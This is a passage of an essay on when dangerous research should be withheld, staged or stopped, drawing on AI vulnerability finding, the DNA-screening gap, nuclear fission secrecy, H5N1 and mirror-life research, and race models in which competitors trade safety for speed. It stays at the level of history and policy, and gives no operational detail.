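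Anthropic did not release the model to the public at first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to several dozen organizations that build or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. Mozilla soon reported that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

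That is a substantial benefit for Firefox, but Mozilla has a paid security team and can update most copies of the browser automatically. Many other programs depend on a few volunteers. According to Anthropic, when it announced the programme, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. They had not had long to respond, but the figure suggests that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

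AI can speed up repairs too. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a contest that ended in August 2025. In it, automatic systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average to produce a repair. In ordinary use, someone still has to check that a repair works and doesn't break anything else. Even human programmers sometimes fail to fix a flaw completely, and a hospital may not be able to restart its machines whenever an update arrives.

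In the worked example, a widely available model that finds flaws raises *c*, because attackers who use it may find the same ones. If *c* for a flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected harm from staying silent becomes six times as large, and a long wait before publication is much harder to justify. The same model raises *f* only if makers can produce repairs faster and owners install them. Early access gives defenders time to raise *f* before *c* rises. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of an early-access programme. A better one would be the share of computers repaired by the time attackers could find the flaws themselves.

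### Buying time for a repair

OpenAI had tried a different kind of head start with GPT-2, a system that wrote plausible text. In February 2019, the company announced the system but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news or fake reviews. It released them in stages over the following months. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own copy, partly to show that the delay was futile.

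Their copy showed that people with some training in AI would likely have obtained the same capability even without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many potential attackers have less skill and computing power than the two students who made the copy, so a delay might still have held some of them back.

The larger difficulty was that defenders could do little with the extra time. A software maker with 90 days' notice can repair its program, but there was no comparable fix for readers who might believe a fake article. Some researchers hoped to detect artificial text automatically. A team at the University of Washington built a system called Grover that wrote fake news, so that they could learn to recognize it. They found that after a detector had removed the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also use it to discard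 the articles it would catch, so the team had a reason not to make the detector freely available either.

A staged release is therefore most useful when someone is working on a defence that will be ready before the next stage. In 2025, researchers showed how this could work even with a biological danger.

### A gap in DNA screening

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* in October 2025 that this software could miss some versions of harmful proteins redesigned with AI tools. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

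Publishing the full finding at the start would have been reckless, because attackers would have learned which orders might get through before anyone could stop them. This made it an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Keeping it secret was also risky, because other people already had access to protein design tools and might have found the gap themselves.

The researchers told the organizations that make the screening software and a few biosecurity experts about the problem, and worked with them privately on a repair. They published only after the repair, which let the software catch, on average, about 97% of the designs that the team considered most likely to be dangerous.

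Researchers handle a flaw in a web browser in much the same way. A few organizations supplied much of the screening software, so the team could contact them privately, and each could improve its own product without any action by the public. Although the danger was biological, the flaw was in software, so defenders could repair it. If the team had published a way to make a virus more contagious, defenders would have had no such repair to make, which is why the influenza experiments of the 2010s caused such a bitter dispute.

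The team also went further than software researchers usually do, publishing the general results but withholding the details an attacker could use. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva non-profit, holds this material and decides who may see it. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and people who request access must show who they are and why they need it. This is *tiered disclosure*, which controls who receives the knowledge, whereas a staged release controls when everyone receives it.

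Tiered access to the details makes sense because the fix to the screening software was incomplete. If about 3% of the most worrying designs still get through, the details remain useful to an attacker even after publication. Not every company that sells DNA screens its orders, and many countries don't require screening, so the improved software protects people only where companies use it. Publishing the general result may encourage governments to require screening without showing anyone how to evade it.

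This arrangement also prevents other scientists from checking the whole study unless the gatekeeper admits them, and a capable researcher at an unknown institution may find it harder to prove that she is trustworthy than a less capable one at Harvard. The gatekeeper can also approve someone who leaks the material, and a single leak permanently ends the protection. The gatekeeper therefore has to keep the group small enough to trust but large enough to include the people who will find the next gap.

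## Can dangerous research be stopped or its results withheld?

A gatekeeper can restrict access to a finding only if the researchers who made it agree to hand it over. Hawking's premise that progress will not stop is probably right about science as a whole but may be wrong about a single experiment or paper. Physicists tested that premise in 1939, influenza researchers tested it in 2011, and biologists are testing it now.

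### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard had worried about a nuclear chain reaction for longer than anyone else. According to the historian Weart (*Scientists with a secret*, 1976), Szilard patented his ideas in Britain in the 1930s to gain some control over their use, and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues disliked secrecy on principle. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

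In December 1938, scientists discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the reaction would sustain itself. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real and preparing for it.

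On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss fission research privately and publish nothing if uranium released neutrons. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that probably every nuclear laboratory was studying fission, and he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

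Szilard nearly got physicists to withhold their results anyway. German troops had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi agreed to delay the Columbia group's papers because most of his colleagues wanted to. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

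Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and his team could not imagine every laboratory keeping to an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A news agency had already reported, wrongly, that Americans had published the same result before them. The team also expected the manuscripts to leak and assumed that German physicists already understood the importance of fission. Because they pictured a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium, they did not expect anyone to build one for many years.

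Weart writes that in fact only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The plan failed even though only two groups were at the front of the field, partly because one of them thought it had many more competitors.

In April, Joliot's team published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. A physicist warned the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. He also thinks Szilard had very nearly succeeded in getting physicists to withhold such results.

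### The graphite measurement

After the war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard held back his reactor calculations and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold his thesis.

In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The reactor they had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. But George Pegram, the respected physicist who oversaw the Columbia work, made the same request, and Fermi kept the result secret.

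Later that year, German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They gave up on carbon and tried to use heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

The missing graphite paper probably delayed the German programme somewhat, but it was not the only obstacle. In 1941, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realized that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad result, but the army still preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite seemed too expensive. Pegram and Fermi also could not have known that the Germans would make a mistake. If the Germans had measured correctly, secrecy would have delayed them by a few months at most.

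Soon afterwards, the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. Szilard persuaded him to withhold it by implying that the government was setting up a secrecy scheme, although it was leaving the matter to the physicists. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described because they had not noticed its connection with fission.

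The outcry over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, succeed where Szilard had failed. Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee approved the harmless ones and withheld the rest, promising to publish those later with their original dates so that nobody would lose credit. American physicists had set up this censorship across their whole field within weeks, without any help from the government.

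The scientists who withheld their results to keep the atomic bomb from Hitler continued the research, and their secret work went into an American bomb. The episode shows that scientists can withhold results, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they can give up a discovery.

### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

Withholding papers does little once the weapon exists and many people know how it works. Bostrom wrote that people cannot un-invent what they have invented, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that in a sense they can. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains, explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words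 and perhaps nobody can. For example, a recipe may tell a baker to knead the dough until it feels right, but someone has to show her what that feels like.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers that designing a bomb takes a lot of judgement that equations and drawings don't capture. If countries stopped designing bombs and the last designers retired without training anyone, that judgement would be lost even though the equations and drawings survived. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention in an "important (though qualified) sense".

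An American experiment from the 1960s seems to offer limited evidence that withholding research results doesn't stop others from designing a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. They succeeded on paper, but they didn't have to build a bomb and make it work. Experienced Livermore staff also told them how their proposed tests would have turned out, help that a country starting from nothing would not have.

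Later designers would also have the advantage of knowing from the start that a bomb is possible, which nobody knew in 1939. A written record of which methods had worked would save them years of failed attempts, even if they had to learn the practical skills again.

Other obstacles to building a nuclear weapon may matter more than skill. Joy mentioned the scarcity of uranium and plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds the need for processing plants, money, and institutions that can run a large project. Guarding the materials may therefore reduce the risk more than waiting for weapon designers to retire.

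The dispute matters most for disarmament. Some people hope that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter each other by being able to rebuild them quickly. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes the policy analyst Christopher Ford, who warns that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence. Ford accepts that the disarmament writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. Both points can be true, because forgetting delays rebuilding even if it does not prevent it. If rebuilding took five years instead of six months, inspectors would have ten times as long to notice it.

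All this assumes that countries have already stopped designing bombs, and stopping is the hardest part. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* argues that people abandon a technology because it has become useless, and don't have to forget how to make it first. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as only one part of lasting disarmament, along with changes in materials, institutions and what the weapons mean to people. Forgetting can help a political decision to disarm last, but countries still have to make that decision.

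Letting bomb-design skills fade can make existing bombs less safe. The people who know how to design a bomb are often the ones who know how to keep an old one from going off by accident, so a country should dismantle its bombs before it lets those skills fade.

### An influenza that could spread

Skill also limits who can work with dangerous germs, but in 2011 two skilled teams caused alarm. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. They argued that the answer would help governments judge how seriously to take H5N1, help people monitoring outbreaks know which changes to look for, and help with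 vaccines.

The virus was useful as a warning only if it resembled one that might infect people, and that resemblance also made it dangerous. *A Plea for Caution*, a 2012 critique, points out that the whole purpose of the work was to imitate adaptation to humans. It argues that the work would bring limited benefits, and only if an unlikely event occurred, while an accidental release could kill millions. It recommends confining such work to a few laboratories with the highest level of security.

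American government advisers first asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. A plan to give those details only to approved scientists was never carried out, partly because nobody had a system for it. In March 2012, the advisers changed their minds about revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both that year. Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers had voluntarily halted this kind of work. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013.

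The American government then set conditions for funding. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, researchers had to show that such a virus could arise naturally, that the question was important for public health, and that they could not answer it with a safer method. They also had to expect to share the results widely. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected that influenza researchers had ended the halt themselves, without a decision by governments or international bodies.

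The halt did not shrink the field. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists announced they wanted to do similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. No international rules existed for deciding whether they should.

In 2014, the White House went further and paused federal funding for this kind of research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department issued new rules for deciding which experiments to fund. Two scientists who advise the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the rules' principles reasonable but thought the government could strengthen the review process.

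### One pandemic in 33 billion years

During the pause, the two sides published estimates of the risk that differed enormously. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, sets them side by side. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, used records of infections caught in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put the average at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. (The lower figure uses the 0.1% chance. With 0.01%, it would be 200.)

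Fouchier started from the same data but calculated that his work would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. That rate is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

The gap comes mainly from how much each side thinks safety precautions reduce the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory making a dangerous new virus would have roughly as many infections as other laboratories at the same biosafety level. Fouchier argued that his laboratory's extra precautions made it far safer.

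Suppose that a laboratory takes seven extra precautions, each of which stops nine out of ten accidents. If the precautions fail independently, together they reduce the risk by a factor of 10 million. But if one accident in 1,000 defeats all of them, perhaps because a worker mistakes the live virus for a harmless sample and handles it outside the protected area, they can't reduce the risk by much more than a factor of 1,000. Starting from the Lipsitch and Inglesby range, the laboratory would then cause a pandemic about once in 1 million to 10 million years, rather than once in billions of years.

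Fouchier had a reasonable point that an average can be misleading, since the infection records cover ordinary work by many laboratories and a careful one may be much safer. But governments have to make rules for every laboratory that takes up the work, including less careful ones, so the average becomes more relevant as the field grows.

Whether the research is worth doing depends almost entirely on these assumptions. If the chance is 3 in 100 billion and the death toll matches the highest estimate, the research would cause an average of about four deaths per century, and even a slightly better vaccine would justify it. Under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, a single laboratory would usually have to save thousands of lives a year to justify its risk. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) also applies a test from the Nuremberg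 Code, a set of principles for research on people. The benefits must be large enough to offset the danger to life, and scientists must be unable to get them by safer means.

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific made a third estimate for the American government during the pause. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this type of research anywhere in the United States would start a global pandemic. The article doubles this chance to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious a risk as accidents. It then multiplies by four to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of the research is American and that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or up to about 8% over a decade.

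Better data would help more than further calculations. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the Gryphon assessment, called for basic research on laboratory safety. Observers could count how often people handling harmless samples make mistakes and how often each precaution catches those mistakes. This would be almost purely control knowledge, since hardly any of it would help someone make a weapon.

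### From review to prohibition

The American government changed its policy again after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2024, the White House expanded the range of experiments that needed special review, though by less than it had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A year later, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous.

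A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results. These include making a germ spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of germs, but this policy covers any biological agent.

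If the danger is less clear, a single independent body reviews the proposal, so an agency no longer judges its own grants alone. Researchers have to stop and report within 24 hours if their work unexpectedly meets the definition. If they fail to recognize or report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Even the United States has not stopped all such research. Its ban applies only to federal money, and according to the policy, stopping the rest would take new legislation. The policy also allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns.

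The policy was not fully in force in early October 2026. The government had until the second half of the month to set up the review body, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the implementation date. The 2025 suspension continues until then. It covers 40 projects at the National Institutes of Health, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic.

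Even supporters of tighter control have doubts. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the government could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objects that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology fears the ban will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

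In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and reads it as ruling out experiments like those on H5N1. He also likes the review of unclear cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

Gronvall's objection is strong against punishing researchers for results they honestly didn't expect, but weaker against the ban itself. It was clear what the H5N1 researchers were trying to find out. A rule about an experiment's aim is fairly easy to apply in advance, but applying one about its possible results takes judgement. The tuberculosis projects suggest that this judgement can be wrong, and each mistake may delay a treatment.

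### Mirror life

The American government's list of prohibited results includes, in a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one of them. It builds proteins from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed parts. *Mirror life* would be an organism, probably a bacterium at first, made of the opposite forms.

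In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had considered creating one a long-term goal but changed their minds when they analysed the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to create a mirror organism was at least a decade away.

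The scientists argue that immune systems might miss a mirror bacterium because they detect germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses and other organisms that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could then multiply in soil, water, people, animals and plants. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), the scientists write that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm".

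But a mirror bacterium would also have disadvantages. Many of the nutrients around it would have the wrong shape for it to eat. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have noted that its shape could make it less able to infect ordinary cells, as well as harder for immune systems to detect. Researchers can test parts of the argument with single mirror molecules, which don't pose the same danger because they can't reproduce. To observe the complete effect, researchers would have to make the organism, and the knowledge might then come too late.

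The warning seems to have changed what scientists want to do. In 2025, John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said almost everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea. Scientists know of no group trying to make it, according to Focus.ua's *"Дзеркальне життя" — дуже погана ідея*.

Governments have moved more slowly. According to the *Science* news report, no government has passed a law against research on creating mirror cells, and some scientists consider a ban premature. The American rule covers only federal funding. In 2026, a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General warned that mirror cells might cause a catastrophe. That July, the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating them, and in September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the problem.

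The scientists disagree more about the work that might lead to a mirror organism than about the organism itself. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and almost nobody wants to ban them. But cheaper methods of making them would also bring a mirror cell closer. The Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at mirror life, while leaving useful molecules alone. This policy will be harder to enforce as the methods for making the molecules improve.

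For now, mirror life is the closest thing to the relinquishment Joy wanted, and it supports Sagan's view that understanding a danger can lead people to avoid it. The scientists who studied its effects had the skills to work towards a mirror organism, but they decided against it before anyone had made one and built a laboratory, company or career around it.

### Why some restraint holds

Mirror life has so far been an easy test of whether dangerous research can be stopped, because people are giving up something they could not have had for years. But mirror life differs from fission and influenza in more than how many years away it is.

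Scientists could explain why mirror bacteria would be dangerous without showing anyone how to make them. But in 1939, Szilard could not tell Joliot why work on neutrons from uranium should stay secret without mentioning the chain reaction and the bomb. The influenza researchers had a different difficulty, because their strongest evidence that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus was a virus they had made.

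Research is also easier to stop when people can get its benefits without the danger. Drug makers can use mirror molecules without a mirror organism, so they lose little from the ban. Joliot's team wanted nuclear power, which depended on the same chain reaction as the bomb. Influenza researchers can answer some questions with safer methods, but to learn whether a particular change would let a virus spread, they may see no good substitute for making the change. Companies that pause work on AI face a similar problem, because the model they are worried about is often the one they hope to sell.

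A small number of capable groups makes agreement easier, but it was not enough in 1939, when there were only two. The French needed to know how few competitors they had and to believe that the others would keep their word. Breit did better partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few journals, so he could check whether people complied. A ban on mirror life could be checked in a similar way through the companies that supply unusual molecules.

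Rivalry makes scientists more willing to keep research secret but less willing to stop it. In 1940, fear of Germany persuaded American physicists to withhold their results, but it also gave them a reason to continue the research as fast as they could. A secrecy rule can therefore succeed in conditions where a rule against doing the research would fail.

Mirror bacteria may be less tempting to rival governments, since the bacteria could infect the country that made them and a government that wanted to win a war would have better options. The risk of infection at home would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone, but at present such a person would need help from some of the world's best synthetic biologists. An agreement among those biologists is much easier to reach now than it will be when thousands of people have the skill.

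## Do competitors spend added safety on more risk?

Biologists could agree not to make mirror life partly because none of them had much to gain by making it first. Companies or governments racing to build a valuable technology do gain from being first, so if they learn how to make it safer, they may use that knowledge to go faster. Knowledge that would help any one of them alone can then leave all of them in as much danger as before, or more.

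### One careful captain

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can't expect to lose by looking at free information before deciding. Suppose a ferry captain earns $10,000 from a crossing in calm weather but loses $100,000 in a storm, and storms come on 20% of days. If she always sailed, she would lose $12,000 a day on average, so she stays in port and earns nothing.

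Now suppose she gets a free forecast that is right on 95% of calm days and 95% of stormy days. If she sails only when it predicts calm, she makes a calm crossing on 76% of days, meets a storm on 1%, and earns an average of $6,600 a day. If the forecast were useless, she could ignore it and stay in port as before.

In symbols, if *a* is her choice, *X* is the information and *U* is how good the result is for her, then

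E[maxₐ E(*U* | *a*, *X*)] ≥ maxₐ E(*U* | *a*)

On the left, she chooses after seeing the information, and on the right she chooses before. The left side can't be smaller because she can still make the choice she would have made without it.

Good's theorem is about expected utility, which means how well things go on average by the captain's own standards. It doesn't guarantee less risk. The forecast makes her better off, even though she now meets a storm about every 100 days and never met one before she had it.

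The theorem also assumes that the information changes only her own decision. Suppose one of 100 families will get a disease that costs $200,000 to treat, and nobody knows which. They could share the cost by agreeing to pay $2,000 each. But if a free public test identifies the family before they sign, the other 99 will sensibly refuse to join, and that family will have to pay everything. If the families fear a ruinous bill, they would all have preferred, beforehand, that nobody ran the test.

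### Seat belts and brakes

The captain's response to the forecast is an example of *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each act safer. In 1975, the American economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had done this enough to cancel the benefit of the car safety rules that the United States introduced in the 1960s. The rules required features such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was no lower. He also found some evidence that pedestrians made up a larger share of the deaths.

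We can measure compensation by its offset, the share of a safeguard's benefit that it cancels. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 deaths if nobody changed how they drove, but bolder driving causes 30 other deaths. The offset is 30%, and the safeguard saves 70 lives. If the offset is above 100%, the safeguard does more harm than good. Peltzman claimed an offset of about 100%.

Most later evidence has not supported an offset that large. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt use across the United States as states made belts compulsory. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. If belts had made drivers careless, we would expect more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this.

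In a well-known test in the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without antilock brakes. The two groups had about the same accident rate, and drivers with antilock brakes braked hard more often. Drivers may compensate more for better brakes than for seat belts because they can feel the difference in braking on every trip, whereas a seat belt makes no difference until there is a crash.

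American road deaths per mile fell by about 80% between 1966 and 2019. Better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving all contributed, so the fall doesn't show how well any one rule worked. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers always cancel out safety gains by taking more risks. They seem to offset part of a gain more often than all of it, and how much they offset depends on the safeguard.

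The evidence from roads may understate how much competitors would use added safety to go faster. Most drivers gain little by arriving before the car in the next lane, but people competing for a large prize have a stronger reason to speed up.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a contest. They had AI in mind but wrote that the model could apply to any technology with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. Each team has three properties:

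- *Capability* is how good the team is at building the technology. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *Safety* is how many precautions the team chooses to take, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- *Enmity*, *e*, is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with safety *s* succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds.

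Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore overtake if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.4 lowers the chance to 20%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader can choose complete safety.

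Both teams would prefer a safer race. But if only the leader took more precautions, the second team would take fewer and overtake it.

### When it is better not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
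|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing. In the top row, capability varies so much that a small cut in safety would hardly improve a team's chance of winning, so teams that know nothing take every precaution. Learning that they are far apart in capability can't make them any safer, but if they learn that they are close, they cut their precautions to win.

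It is less clear whether a team that knows its own capability should also know its rivals'. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. Teams that know their rivals' capability as well take risks when they are close in capability. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower, telling teams about each other's capability makes the race safer.

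These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting luck affect who wins. In its model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a number called *decisiveness* determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10.

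They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states are more likely to gain by cutting safety. They also found that states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, except when the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close.

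Better information might have helped in the case of the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a 1947 *Newsweek* article in which Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. A government that wrongly thinks it is in a close race has the same reason to cut corners on safety as one that is.

Competitors can also make a race safer by reducing what the loser stands to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model of Armstrong and colleagues a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose both teams pledge half, and each values a dollar given to these causes as much as 80 cents of its own profits. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.72. But the teams have to believe that the winner will keep its pledge,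 even though winning may make it powerful enough to break it.

### Two ways to make a race safer

The information discussed so far has been about rivals. Knowledge about safety itself can have a different effect, as we can see by adding it to the race between two teams. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster starts at 60%.

Suppose researchers find a way to take the same precautions while losing only half as much speed. The second team now has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, so it is less tempted to try. The leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

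Now suppose that precautions slow a team down as much as before, but researchers make carelessness less dangerous. A team with no precautions causes a disaster with probability *q*, rather than with certainty, and a team with safety *s* does so with probability *q*(1 − *s*). Overtaking then reduces the second team's chance of success by only *q*Δ, so it is more tempted to overtake. To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to take fewer precautions, until its chance of success falls to *q*Δ/*e*. It never has to lower its safety below Δ, because at that level the second team can't overtake even with no precautions.

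| What researchers discover | Risk if nobody reacts | Risk after both teams react |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Precautions that cost half as much speed | 60% | 20% |
| A way to make carelessness 10% less dangerous | 54% | 64% |
| A way to make carelessness 50% less dangerous | 30% | 40% |

In one very simple model, a small reduction in the danger makes disaster more likely, because competitors more than offset it by taking extra risks. A large reduction makes disaster less likely, but by less than if competitors didn't react. These results suggest that researchers should pay attention to which kind of control knowledge they produce. Making precautions easier to take seems more likely to reduce risk than making carelessness less dangerous.

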